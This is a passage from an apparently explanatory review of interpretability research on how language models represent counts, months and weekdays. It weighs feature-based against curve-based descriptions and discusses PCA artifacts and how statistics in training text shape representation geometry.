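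To count characters, the model starts with the length of each token, which is already encoded in the vector it first assigns to that token. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged these vectors for each token length from 1 to 14 characters, the averages lay roughly on a circle that also rose and fell in a third direction.

Attention heads in the first two layers then estimate the sum of the lengths. (An attention head takes a weighted average of information from earlier positions, transforms it linearly, and adds the result to the current position.) A typical head attends to the last newline while the line is short, then shifts to the most recent tokens. Tokens average about four characters, so a head that stays on the newline for the first four tokens pushes the estimate towards 4 × 4 = 16 characters. If it then spreads its attention over eight tokens and the newline is no longer among them,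 the line must have at least 12 tokens, and the head pushes the estimate towards 48 characters. The head also adjusts for recent tokens that are longer or shorter than average.

Each of these heads in the first layer moves the activation along a nearly straight line, but the heads change over at different points, so their sum traces a curve. Five first-layer heads predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads from the first two layers reach 0.97. Gurnee and colleagues left out the MLPs because attention affected the count four times as much as they did.

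### Ten features and one curve

Gurnee and colleagues looked for the count in a dictionary of 10 million features, trained with a variant of the SAE that covers several layers at once. Ten features rose and fell smoothly with the character count. Two neighbouring features, for example, respond to counts of roughly 35 to 55 and 45 to 65. The ranges widen as the count grows, as they do for neurons in animals that respond to number. At most counts two features are active, and their relative strengths show where the count lies between their peaks.

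The researchers also averaged the layer-2 activations for each count from 1 to 150. Six principal components captured 95 per cent of the variation among these averages. The averages form a curve that is something like a helix in the first three components and a more complicated twist in the next three. The curve thus has an intrinsic dimension of one and an embedding dimension of about six. When Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt the activations from the ten features alone, the new averages followed the curve closely, with slight kinks near the features' directions. The duality claim rests largely on this match, because ten feature strengths, most of them zero, recover nearly the same average activation as one position along the curve.

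A linear probe still works (R² = 0.985) because the curve advances steadily in one direction, and the probe uses that direction and ignores the bends in the others. In the same way, you can work out how many steps someone has climbed on a spiral staircase from their height alone.

### Why one dimension is too few and 150 too many

If the model stored the count as a distance from zero along a line, neighbouring counts would have to be far enough apart to remain distinguishable despite noise. With even spacing, the vector for 150 would be 150 times as long as the vector for 1. Transformers rescale activations before most components use them, which would remove much of that difference in length.

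A line also makes it hard to compare the count with the width, because attention heads compare two vectors by multiplying them. Multiplying 45 characters by a width of 50 gives 2,250, while multiplying 60 by a width of 100 gives 6,000, although the first line is nearly full and the second is not. Suppose instead that each count and each width is a point on a circle of radius 1, with two degrees per character. The product of the two vectors is then

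cos(2° × (width − count)),

which depends only on the space remaining. It is the same for 45 characters out of 50 as for 95 out of 100.

However, one slow circle is imprecise, because two counts that differ by five have a similarity of cos 10°, or 0.98. Adding a second circle of equal size that turns five times as fast lowers the similarity to the average of cos 10° and cos 50°, or 0.81, so nearby counts are easier to tell apart. This is one reason for a curve to bend through more than two dimensions.

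At the other extreme, 150 perpendicular directions would keep all the counts apart, but they would use a lot of space for one quantity. They would also make 42 as different from 43 as from 140. A useful code should instead give similar vectors to similar counts, because the estimate has errors. When Gurnee and colleagues trained probes to choose among the 150 counts, the typical error was about five characters.

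Packing the counts into a few dimensions makes some distant counts more similar than closer ones. In the example with two circles, the similarity between two counts falls to about −0.1 when they are 18 apart, then climbs back to 0.65 at 36 apart. Gurnee and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in Claude 3.5 Haiku and called it ringing. Nearby counts have similar vectors, more distant ones have negative similarity, and still more distant ones have positive similarity again. The ringing appears as ripples on the curve, which become stronger over the first few layers as the estimate of the count becomes sharper.

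To see whether ripples need a special explanation, the researchers simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions. Each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled the rest. The points settled into a rippled curve with the same kind of ringing. In three dimensions, the curve resembled the seam of a baseball, the shape that others had found for colours, dates and years. We should therefore expect ripples when many ordered values share a few dimensions, and they are weak evidence about what a model does with those values. The next section explains why the ripples take the form of sine waves.

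### Comparing the count with the width

At each newline, the model stores the width of the line that just ended. These widths have their own family of features and their own curve. An attention head multiplies the current activation by one matrix to get a query, and each earlier activation by another to get a key. It attends most to the positions whose keys best match the query.

Before this step, the two curves are barely aligned. The directions for count and width are most similar when the two numbers are equal, but even then their cosine similarity is only about 0.25. In one head, which Gurnee and colleagues call a boundary head, the maximum similarity rises to about 1 and occurs at widths slightly larger than the count. A randomly chosen head in the same layer shows almost no pattern. The boundary head's matrices in effect rotate one curve onto the other with a small offset, so the head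 attends to the newline when the line is almost full. This works for any width because the same rotation works all along the curve.

One such head isn't enough to determine how many characters remain. In the single-circle example, a head with an offset of five characters responds most strongly when five characters remain, but it responds equally when none remain and when ten do. A second head with an offset of ten would distinguish these two cases. Similarly, the output of the first boundary head in Claude 3.5 Haiku is nearly the same with 5 characters remaining as with 17. Two more heads in the same layer have different offsets, and their outputs change most between 10 and 20 characters remaining and between 5 and 15. Each head's output lies close to a straight line, but the three add up to a curve in two dimensions on which the possible amounts of remaining space are evenly spread.

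### Deciding whether the next word fits

About nine tenths of the way through the network, the model represents the remaining space and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces. If it stored both along the same direction, their vectors would add, and eight characters of space with a ten-character word would look the same as ten characters of space with an eight-character word, because both make 18. When the subspaces are perpendicular, a weighted sum can subtract the word's length from the remaining space, and a flat boundary separates the words that fit from those that don't.

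Gurnee and colleagues fitted such a boundary in three dimensions and tested it on real text. Given one place where a line break follows and one where it doesn't, the boundary ranks the two correctly 91 per cent of the time (an AUC of 0.91). Some of the errors arise because the model predicts a different next word from the one in the text. The same distinction appears in the dictionary, where some features are active only when the next word is too long and others only when it just fits. Neither description explains how the model handles words made of several tokens.

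### Deleting, replacing and disrupting the count

To test whether the model uses the count, Gurnee and colleagues deleted the part of one early layer's activation that lies in the count's subspace. Predictions became much worse where the next token was a newline, but not elsewhere. In the "aluminum" prompt, they replaced the average vector for 42 characters with the average for other counts, at the last two tokens in three adjacent early layers. Changing only the subspace's six dimensions changed whether the model broke the line. Substituting different amounts of remaining space later in the computation had the same effect.

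These are good reasons to think the subspace matters, but they don't support one description of it over the other, because each substituted vector is both a point on the curve and a combination of two or three features.

Gurnee and colleagues also used their account to design what they call visual illusions. The string "@@" appears in records of changes to code, where a line's character count may need to start after it. Heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one also attend to this string. Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt, where it has no such role, disrupted the newline prediction. The researchers then tried 180 pairs of characters. Most lowered the newline's probability moderately from its original 0.79 and left it as the top prediction. A few had a much larger effect, and most of these were code symbols or delimiters such as ">>" and "}}". Pairs that drew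 more of the counting heads' attention tended to have a larger effect.

The string also changed the model's answers when the researchers asked it directly which of two lines was shorter, and the answers were consistent with a count that begins at "@@". This strongly supports the account of where the heads attend, since the researchers used that account to predict the failure. It does little to settle whether the count is better described as features or as a curve.

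### The same count in open models

Outsiders can look for the count in open models, though they can't inspect the activations of Claude 3.5 Haiku. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) used 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters. GPT-2 models predicted only 12 to 20 per cent of the line breaks correctly, while the best Gemma 2 model reached 78 per cent. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because Pythia-410m scored 64 per cent and the much larger GPT-2 XL scored 20 per cent. The R² of linear probes for the count ranged from 0.36 in GPT-2 to 0.87 in Gemma-2-9B, and the probes worked best somewhere between layers 3 and 18, later than in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

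T-Tech also found SAE features that each respond to a limited range of counts, with peaks spread across almost the whole line. Projecting the average activations onto the span of these features hardly changed the curves for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. This test is easier to pass than the one Gurnee and colleagues used. Three principal components hold most of the variation in these curves, and a modest number of suitable directions can span those components even if the features' strengths encode the count badly. T-Tech did not run any interventions.

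In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) intervened on layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B, where three components accounted for 96.8 per cent of the variation in average activations across character counts. Deleting these components raised the model's average error in predicting line breaks from 7.6 to 22.5 characters at a line width of 150 characters, while deleting a random three-dimensional subspace had almost no effect.

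They also tried to improve the model by training a small set of added weights to move its activations towards a chosen shape, without rewarding correct line breaks. The table gives the average error after this training, over widths up to 300 characters.

| Training target | Error in characters |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 13.5 |
| Ideal helix | 7.3 |
| The count itself, read along one direction | 7.9 |
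| Evenly spaced points on a line | 8.4 |
| The model's own curve, enlarged | 9.0 |
| Correct line breaks (ordinary training) | 4.6 |

The helix did best of the shapes, but only slightly better than the plain count. Most of the improvement seems to come from encoding the count more accurately, whatever the shape. When Todd and colleagues copied only the improved helix coordinates into the original model, the error fell no lower than 12.9, so training had also changed something outside the helix that mattered more.

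The curve in Llama is only loosely a helix. It completes one turn in about 155 characters, roughly the width of the lines in both studies. When Todd and colleagues extended the counts to 300, the share of variance that an ideal helix explained fell from 0.69 to 0.18, because the curve doesn't turn a second time within those three dimensions.

The comparison of two curves also appears in a larger model with a different task. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to write sentences with a set number of words and a given last word. Three heads in layer 18 respond at overlapping distances from the end. The same heads are involved when a prompt contains several random strings of equal length and the model must infer the length of the next one. The target lengths lie on one curve and the current positions on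 another. In two of the three heads, the curves match best where position and length are about equal, and the similarities show ringing.

When Dunefsky and colleagues replaced the activations at the marks that close the earlier strings, the model ended the next string at roughly the substituted length. They replaced whole activations, so this shows where the length is stored but doesn't test the curve. They also searched ordinary text for places where the heads' outputs resembled those near the end of a sentence, and found the ends of tweets, table cells and strings of DNA letters. Two of the three researchers had worked on the Claude study, so the replication is not fully independent, but it suggests that the mechanism is not limited to Claude or to line breaks.

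### What each description makes easier

Gurnee and colleagues began with probes and interventions and made little progress, partly because they were looking for the wrong quantity. They then found separate families of features in the dictionary for the count, the width and the remaining space. They could not tell what each feature did from the texts that activated it, because dozens seemed to be vaguely about newlines. They could distinguish the features only after testing them on text wrapped at controlled widths.

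The curve was more useful once the researchers knew the variable. It let them describe the boundary head's behaviour as a rotation and, after they had found one such head, correctly predict that there would be others. But finding a curve takes a lot of work, and a researcher has to be able to write the variable as a number. The researchers relied entirely on features for the part of the computation that selects the word "aluminum".

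They use the term "complexity tax" for the added complexity of a description that stops at the features. Suppose the width, like the count, has ten features. Each boundary head then involves 100 pairs of a count feature and a width feature, each pair with its own interaction strength, and three heads involve 300. These numbers may all be correct, but it isn't obvious from a list of them that each head applies one rotation. The rotation also depends on the fact that a linear map can slide the curve along itself, which isn't true of most curves that bend this much. Someone could derive this property from the features, but would have little reason to look for it.

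The tax concerns how easily people can understand a description, so it doesn't make the features false. The curve also isn't always the simpler description. If no simple formula describes a shape, a short list of features may be the best summary.

### Whether equal reconstruction makes them equally true

Accurate reconstruction is only weak evidence that a description picks out real units. Six arbitrary perpendicular axes through the count's subspace would reconstruct the activations as well as the curve does, but nobody would call them the network's features. We therefore need evidence beyond reconstruction to treat either the ten features or the curve as units.

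The two descriptions also contain different amounts of information. *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Wei, 2021) discusses the same pair of descriptions in neuroscience, where researchers can study how each neuron responds to a stimulus or how the responses of a whole population are arranged in space. Suppose two neurons respond to an angle θ with strengths cos θ and sin θ. As θ changes, the pair traces a circle. If we rotate the circle by 45 degrees, the neurons respond most at different angles, but the circle has the same shape. We can therefore work out the geometry from the neurons' responses, but different sets of responses can produce the same geometry.

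By the same reasoning, the ten features determine the curve, but many other sets of features would give the same curve. The information the features carry beyond the curve may only describe the dictionary, whereas in a brain such information describes actual cells. Kriegeskorte and Wei add that if noise is equal in all directions, the geometry alone determines how well a linear readout can distinguish any two sets of stimuli. Boundary heads read the count through linear maps, so any of the equivalent sets of features would explain what they can compute equally well.

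Gurnee and colleagues reply that the ten features are in some sense "canonical". Dictionaries of three sizes learned features with very similar ranges, and in each case the ranges widened gradually at higher counts. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the start of the line anchors the first feature and that the others follow from it. For this curve, at least, larger dictionaries did not keep adding features, which Michaud and colleagues had thought they might do.

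The reply has limits. The three dictionaries came from the same training method, so their agreement might reflect the method as much as the model. There was also some splitting, with three features covering counts of about 20 to 45. One was active at all line widths, another was more active on wide lines, and the third was more active near the end of the line. Finally, a ring of weekdays, unlike a line, has no starting point to anchor its features.

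Bhalla and colleagues argue that the features that tile a manifold have geometric meaning only as a whole group. If that is right, the equivalence holds between the curve and the whole group, so it does not justify treating a single feature as a unit.

The two descriptions could also stop being equivalent when the model is unsure of the count. Suppose an ambiguous prompt leaves it with two candidates, 40 and 90. A dictionary can represent this with two separate groups of active features, and a set of 150 probes can assign some probability to each candidate. But the sum of the vectors for 40 and 90 lies off the curve, and the nearest point on the curve may represent neither count. Gurnee and colleagues interpret the distance from zero as the model's confidence, but a single confidence value isn't enough to identify the second candidate. They did not study how the model handles uncertainty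 about its count, so the equivalence is untested in such cases.

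## Circles and curves produced by the method or by text statistics

The views described so far rely on circles and curves that could be misleading for two reasons. First, the analysis might create the shape, in which case almost any ordered data would give a similar picture. Second, the shape might exist in the activations, but only because certain words tend to occur near each other in the training text, in which case the network may not use it for anything.

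### Why similar neighbours give sine waves

PCA gives each point a position along each component, so for the seven weekdays a component is a list of seven numbers, v(0) to v(6). Let s(d) be the similarity (the dot product) of two days that are d steps apart around the week, and suppose that similarity depends on nothing else. PCA then looks for lists that satisfy

s(0)·v(j) + s(1)·[v(j+1) + v(j−1)] + s(2)·[v(j+2) + v(j−2)] + s(3)·[v(j+3) + v(j−3)] = λ·v(j)

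for every day j, where the numbering starts again after Sunday. In words, replacing each number with a similarity-weighted sum of all seven must change the size of the list but not its pattern. The factor λ measures how much variance the component accounts for.

Now try a wave, v(j) = cos(θj), where θ is 360/7 degrees or a whole multiple of it. A standard identity gives

cos(θ(j+d)) + cos(θ(j−d)) = 2cos(θd) · cos(θj).

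Each pair of days on either side of j therefore contributes a multiple of cos(θj), and the whole left-hand side is λ·cos(θj), with

λ = s(0) + 2s(1)cos θ + 2s(2)cos 2θ + 2s(3)cos 3θ.

The wave sin(θj) works for the same reason and has the same λ. Components therefore come in pairs, and plotting the slowest cosine against the slowest sine puts the days on a circle.

Suppose the similarity is 1 between a day and itself, 0.6 between neighbours, 0.3 between days two steps apart and 0.1 between days three steps apart. The pair of waves that goes round once a week then has λ = 1.43, the pair that goes round twice has 0.32, and the pair that goes round three times has 0.25. The first two components hold 72 per cent of the variance, and a plot of them shows a perfect ring. If all pairs of different days were equally similar, all three values of λ would be the same, and the plane PCA picked would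 depend on noise.

*Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) finds the same link between principal components and waves in physical systems on a grid, when shifting the grid doesn't change their statistics.

On a straight sequence, the points near the ends lack neighbours on one side, so the pairing fails there and the waves have to adjust. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, worked out what happens when the dissimilarity of two points at distance d is 1 − e^(−d), which rises steeply at first and then levels off. For a point at position x between 0 and 1, the first two components are approximately

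sin(3.67(x − ½)) and cos(6.39(x − ½)).

Along the sequence, the first goes from −0.97 through 0 to 0.97, while the second rises from −1 to 1 and falls back to −1, so plotting the second against the first gives an arch.

The arch appears because dissimilarity grows more slowly than distance. If three points are one unit apart in a row, neighbours have a dissimilarity of 0.63 and the two ends have one of 0.86. A straight line would put the ends 1.26 apart (twice 0.63), so the row has to bend to match these dissimilarities.

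Diaconis and colleagues used multidimensional scaling, a relative of PCA that starts from a table of dissimilarities, and the choice of dissimilarity can bend a straight line. PCA on activations can't do this because it only rotates the points and drops some dimensions, so if a PCA plot of activations shows an arch, the activations bend. It would be a mistake to treat the bend as a second variable, or to think it needs an explanation beyond similarity falling off with distance. The ripples in the character-count curve are the faster waves of the same family.

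### Horseshoes and phantom oscillations

Statisticians have seen these arches for decades and call them horseshoes. Diaconis and colleagues found two in the 2005 votes of the US House of Representatives. They compared 401 members by how often each pair disagreed across 669 votes, and each party formed its own horseshoe. The order of members along the curves mostly matched independent ratings of how liberal they were. The arches were therefore evidence of a real hidden variable, although their height didn't represent a second one.

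However, the order along the curves was not exactly the variable that the ratings measured. Two Republicans, Mary Bono and Gil Gutknecht, both had ratings of 15 per cent but ranked 248th and 373rd. Each had taken the liberal side on three of the twenty rated votes, but not on any of the same votes.

A random walk produces the same pattern with even less underlying structure. In *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) studied a popular way of plotting a network's weights as they change during training. They proved that if a point takes n random steps in a space with far more than n dimensions, its position along the k-th principal component after t steps is proportional to cos(πkt/n). The steps between any two positions are nearly perpendicular to one another, so the squared distance between the positions is proportional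 to the number of steps, which is the condition that produces waves.

The k-th component of a long random walk holds 6/(π²k²) of the variance, which is 61 per cent for the first and 15 per cent for the second. The first six together hold about 91 per cent, close to the 95 per cent that six components held for the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A high share of variance in a few components therefore does little by itself to distinguish a representation of a count from a random walk.

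Similar patterns have misled neuroscientists. Shinn's *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023) showed that PCA produces oscillating components from signals that are merely smooth, or that are copies of one brief signal shifted in time. In a commentary on that paper, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023), Dyer and Kording stress that very different data can share the same principal components. They illustrate this with an ordinary cloud of points, separate clusters, and a line drawing of a dinosaur.

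*Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives a small example of how a shift can do this. Every neuron has the same bell-shaped response z(t), but neuron i responds with strength aᵢ and a small time shift τᵢ. Its response is then approximately

aᵢz(t) + aᵢτᵢz′(t),

where z′ is the slope of z. PCA finds one component shaped like the bell and another shaped like its slope, which rises and then dips. Plotted against each other, they trace a loop, though the neurons share one signal and nothing rotates.

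Shuffling the data can show that such a loop has been misinterpreted. *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings* (2019) re-examined recordings in which neural activity appeared to rotate during reaching movements. The researchers shuffled the experimental conditions separately for each neuron, which destroyed any condition-specific coordination between neurons. The rotation remained, so it could not be evidence of that coordination.

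### How much seven points can show

Seven points in a plane always have some order around their centre, so a plot of weekdays will always look a little like a ring. The evidence is whether the days appear in calendar order. If we ignore where the ring starts and which way it runs, n points have (n − 1)!/2 possible orders, which is 360 for the weekdays and 19,958,400 for the months. So a plot made without using the labels is very unlikely to put the months in calendar order by coincidence.

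Luck could explain a correctly ordered plot more easily for weekdays than for months if someone looks at enough plots. Plotting every pair of the top five components at each of 32 layers gives 320 plots. If these were independent random arrangements, the chance that at least one would show the weekdays in order would be about 59 per cent, compared with about 1 in 62,000 for months. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so there are fewer than 320 independent tries, but one correctly ordered weekday plot from a long search is still modest evidence.

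The months can also appear in the right order without forming a circle. If they lie along an arch, with January at one end and December at the other, their order around the centre is the same as on a circle. The sequence closes only if December is about as close to January as June is to July.

Fitting a probe to labels removes most of the evidence that a circle would otherwise provide. A linear map plus a shift can send any three points that aren't in a line to any three places. It can do the same with seven points if none lies in the flat space through the other six, and in 4,096 dimensions that is almost certain. A probe can therefore place the seven weekday averages exactly on the corners of a regular heptagon in any of the 360 orders, whatever the network has learned. Engels and colleagues first reduced the activations to five components for their circular probe, but this still leaves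 enough freedom to place any six of the seven averages exactly.

We can check such a probe by holding out a value. Suppose we fit the map to six days of the week, using the smallest weights that work, and then predict where the seventh goes. If the activations for the seven days are at the corners of a simplex, the missing day is equally far from the other six, so the map puts it at the average of their positions on the ring. That average is just past the centre, on the side opposite the day's correct place. If nearby days have similar activations, the missing day should land near the gap it left in the ring.

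Shuffling the labels shows how good a fit can get without any real structure. Storan and colleagues built vectors for the months from word counts in a 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia. After they rotated the predicted circles to fit, the average cosine similarity between the predicted and actual month vectors was 0.96. When they shuffled the month names and fitted again, the average was 0.35 rather than zero, because rotating to fit can always produce some agreement.

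The sine-wave account can also be checked against components beyond the first ring. In the same data, it predicts that the first pair of components should advance 30 degrees per month and the second pair 60, and the medians were 31 and 66. A ring created by fitting labels would not be expected to come with a second one. However, a random walk would pass a similar test, so this check supports only the claim that similarity depends on distance. Researchers have to intervene on the ring to find out whether a network uses it.

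### The circle in a table of word counts

Similarity between neighbours may explain the circle, but we still need to know why a language model gives January and February similar activations. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace the similarity to how often months appear together in text. In English Wikipedia, how often two months occur near each other, compared with chance, depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the year. By this measure, January and February appear together about as often as June and July. They call this translation symmetry, because the statistics stay the same if every month is shifted by one.

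Their proof concerns word embeddings, the older models that give each word one fixed vector. Let r be the number of times two words occur near each other, divided by the number expected by chance. Training approximately makes the dot product of their vectors equal to

2(r − 1)/(r + 1).

The dot product is 0 for words that appear together as often as chance predicts and 1 for words that appear together three times as often. If r, the ratio of actual to chance co-occurrence, depends only on the interval between two months, so does the dot product, and the sine-wave derivation applies. The word counts are then enough to produce the circle, without an arithmetic task or a deep network.

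The measured similarity falls off roughly exponentially with the interval, so Karkada and colleagues could also predict the relative sizes of the waves. The slowest waves are the largest, so a two-dimensional plot shows a plain circle for months and an open arch for years. The faster waves appear as ripples in further dimensions. The predicted shapes agreed well with word embeddings trained on 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia and with activations from Gemma 2 2B, but the predicted absolute sizes were usually inaccurate.

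The exceptions also fit a statistical origin. "May" is out of place in the word embeddings because it is also a verb, but not in Gemma, where the prompt makes clear that it means the month. The curve for years has kinks at the two world wars, which have an unusually large number of Wikipedia articles. For the 48 contiguous US states, a model in which co-occurrence depends only on the distance between two states predicted slow waves across the map. These waves also appeared in Gemma, but only after Karkada and colleagues removed its largest component, which tracked whether a state's name had two tokens.

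### Why the circle survives without its own data

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle of months depends on how often months occur together by removing those statistics from a table of word counts. They set all 144 entries for pairs of months to the value expected by chance, then computed new 1,000-dimensional embeddings for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. They describe this as removing every sentence in which two months occur together, but they did not retrain a language model. The months still formed a circle in the right order. The similarities between them were also close to those in the original table, although the edited table no longer contained them.

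The information must have come from other words. "Ski" occurs near "December" more often than near "August", and the reverse is true of "beach". Karkada and colleagues infer that a hidden variable, the time of year, influences how often many words appear. In their model, word i has a favourite time of year tᵢ, and its probability at time t is

P(i) · [1 + g(t − tᵢ)],

where g is largest at zero and falls away on either side. If the words are otherwise independent, averaging over the year gives the probability that two of them occur together as

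P(i)·P(j) · [1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)],

where K depends only on the gap between their favourite times. The symmetry that the proof had to assume for the months now follows from the hidden variable, and it covers all seasonal words.

The model also explains why the circle is so robust. If 500 words are seasonal, their table has 250,000 entries, and deleting 144 of them barely changes the table's largest components. An embedding with few dimensions keeps only those components and uses them to fill in the missing entries. An embedding with as many dimensions as there are words could reproduce the edited table, including its blanks, and the circle would disappear.

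Karkada and colleagues tested this with a table of 22 words, the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, with the month pairs still blanked out. The months formed a circle again, but not when the seasonal words were replaced with the numbers "one" to "seventeen", which have no season.

These experiments partly support the variable view, since the best explanation of why "ski", "beach" and the months are arranged together involves the time of year. But the time of year explains patterns in the text, and an embedding could inherit those patterns as similarities among words without any later computation reading off a date. Extending this explanation to language models also relies on a resemblance between shapes, because nobody has removed the seasonal statistics from a large model's training data and looked for the circle again.

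### Chords and stars

Storan and colleagues extended the theory from one symmetry, shifting the calendar by a month, to any group of transformations that leaves the co-occurrence statistics unchanged. Each group has its own counterpart of the sine waves, such as the spherical harmonics they found in the star data.

Storan and colleagues' new example is harmony in Bach. Musicians can transpose a chord, moving every note up or down by the same amount, or invert it, which turns major chords into minor ones. They counted how often the 24 major and minor triads occur near each other in 371 chorales. A table that is exactly symmetric under transposition and inversion needs 19 numbers instead of 300, and it accounts for 82 per cent of the variation in the real table. None of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords accounted for nearly as much. The symmetric table also predicted chorales left out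 of the fit about as well as tables with more numbers did.

The theory predicts two interleaved circles, one of major chords and one of minor, and the chord vectors match it with an average cosine similarity of 0.98. The chords follow the circle of fifths, so C sits next to G rather than C sharp. This order follows from the derivation, in which the wave with the largest λ comes first. That wave is the slowest one only if similarity falls off steadily with distance, and in Bach a C major chord appears more often with G major than with C sharp major, even though C sharp is closer to C on the piano keyboard. ChordBERT, a small transformer trained on chord sequences, has the same circles, with a match of 0.91.

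For the stars, Storan and colleagues looked for the statistics in 24 general astronomy books and chose the four in which co-occurrence tracked distance across the sky, 131,000 words in all. Vectors built from these four books matched the true positions with an average cosine similarity of 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled objects and 0.92 for the language model Mistral Large 2. Simulations suggested that 32 to 64 times as much text of this kind would raise the similarity to the model's level. Because they chose the books for having the pattern, the test shows that such text exists and would be enough, but not that the model learned the positions from it. The much larger Wikipedia sample showed no such pattern.

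### A ring made of yes-or-no features

A circle can appear even when every feature is a property by design. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) divided Wikipedia text into blocks of 20 lines or paragraphs and recorded, as a one or a zero, whether each of 10,000 common words occurred in each block. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it, on these records. "January" and "August" are separate features here and can both be present. When the autoencoder had 1,000 dimensions for the 10,000 words, its directions for the twelve months still formed a circle in calendar order.

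The circle helps the network save space. Features with overlapping directions usually interfere with each other, but the overlap is useful if they often occur together. "December" makes "Christmas" more likely, so part of the December vector can help to rebuild "Christmas". If all twelve months are present, their contributions nearly cancel out, so the network doesn't wrongly rebuild "Christmas". The network could hardly rebuild "Beatles" when that was the only word in the input, but the surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81 per cent of the real blocks that contained it.

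When Prieto and colleagues enlarged the compressed layer, the circle of months faded and the month directions became perpendicular. Roman numerals, which are rarer, still lay on an ordered curve. In a smaller test with twelve artificial features whose correlations formed a ring, the network arranged the features in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions, in opposite pairs when it had six to ten, and each on its own axis when it had twelve.

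This result is the best support for the property view from work on text statistics. The network stores twelve yes-or-no facts, although the plot of the months alone could suggest that it stores a variable. The result is a problem for the view that the manifold is the unit of representation, because the same twelve facts form a ring in one network and perpendicular axes in a larger one.

Prieto and colleagues don't think all circles arise this way. They call features like these presence-coding and contrast them with value-coding features, which represent a quantity that the task requires. To produce value-coding features, they trained a small network to predict the direction from one US city to another, such as north-west. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so co-occurrence could not have produced a map. The network still learned one, and a probe fitted to some cities predicted the coordinates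 of the others with an R² of 0.98. Accuracy fell from 98 to 93 per cent when they kept only the two coordinates and replaced everything else with averages, and to 22 per cent when they removed only the coordinates.

The formal definition of value-coding is too weak to separate the two kinds, since it requires only that a weighted sum can recover the quantity. If twelve months have perpendicular directions and one is present at a time, a weighted sum can recover any numbers we assign to the months. The evidence that separates the two kinds therefore comes from the held-out cities and the deletions.

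Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether a shape matches how often the features occur together. If the shape appears even though the features don't tend to occur together, as the map of cities did, the task must have produced it. This test is less helpful for weekdays and months in a language model, because the text contains both calendar-like correlations and questions that calendar arithmetic would answer. To separate the two causes, someone could train a model on text in which the months co-occur in a scrambled order but the arithmetic stays correct, then check which order the circle follows.

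## Whether the space between the points means anything

If a network represents the week as a continuous ring, a point between Tuesday and Wednesday should stand for a time between them. That point may have no meaning if the network instead represents seven separate properties, or one variable with only seven values. In a 2024 note for Anthropic, Chris Olah suggested checking where a model places midnight on Tuesday. A position between the two days would be some evidence of a continuous representation.

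Engels and colleagues ran a version of this test on Mistral 7B. Their earlier plots showed the days only as the seven corners of a heptagon. To test the space between the corners, they wrote phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" for each day, then projected the layer-30 activations onto the top two principal components of the activations for the plain day names. The "very early" points lay closer to the previous day and the "very late" points closer to the next. "Morning" and "evening" had similar effects, and they concluded that the circle reflects a continuous notion of time.

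This evidence came from a plot, so it left open whether the model uses the shift. It also lacked a control to check whether "very rainy" might move a day just as far. Gupta and colleagues tested both possibilities in October 2026. They argue that the claim that a ring is continuous requires both inputs that naturally produce activations between the known points and later behaviour that treats those activations as intermediate values.

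### Steps at layer 2, a slope at layer 28

They took sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", averaged the activations for each day, and fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages, as Wurgaft and colleagues had done. At layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B, they moved the activation at the day's name around this curve in equal steps and measured the effect at the end of the sentence. Each step had almost no effect near a day but a large effect between days, so the response looked like a staircase. This contrast grew in later layers. When they steered at layer 28 instead, the output changed smoothly.

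Wurgaft and colleagues had intervened only at layer 28, to be sure that the model had finished computing the concept. But so close to the output, smooth change is what we should expect on any view. Suppose the remaining layers simply convert the activation into scores by a linear map. Monday's activation puts "Monday" 4 points ahead of "Tuesday", and Tuesday's activation puts it 4 points behind. At a fraction t of the way along a straight line between them, the lead is 4 − 8t, and if we consider only these two words,

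probability of "Tuesday" = 1 / (1 + e^(4 − 8t)).

The probability is 2 per cent at the start, 12 per cent a quarter of the way along, 50 per cent at the midpoint and 88 per cent at three quarters. It rises smoothly even if the model never uses a state between Monday and Tuesday.

The two interventions can also affect different variables. In "What day is two days after Monday?", the model represents the starting day at the token "Monday" and forms the answer at the last token. Steering the starting day produced the intended answer about 70 per cent of the time up to layer 14, but never by layer 22. Steering at the last token had no effect until layer 18 and worked 83 per cent of the time by layer 31. Here too, the response changed in steps when the starting day was steered at layer 2, and gradually when the answer was steered at layer 28.

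### Seven minima in sensitivity

The staircase resembles what researchers call an activation plateau. *Activation plateaus* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) reports that when an activation is moved gradually from one input's value to another's, the output may barely change for most of the way, then shift suddenly. *Activation plateaus and sensitive directions* (Heimersheim and Mendel, 2024) suggested error correction as an explanation. A network that stores many features in superposition has to tolerate small stray contributions, and a flat region around each real state would stop them from changing the output. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) found that such regions emerge during training and are better defined in larger models.

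If flat regions surround the states that a model actually uses, a map of its sensitivity should reveal those states. Let x be the activation at layer 2 and y the activation at layer 28. Gupta and colleagues measured

sensitivity = √(sum over all i and j of (∂yᵢ/∂xⱼ)²),

which is large if small changes to x, in whatever direction, tend to produce large changes in y. They estimated it at 56 positions around the ring and 17 distances from its centre. The map had seven minima, one at each day, and each low region stretched outwards past the ring like a spoke. If every angle stood for a time of the week, there would be no obvious reason for seven minima.

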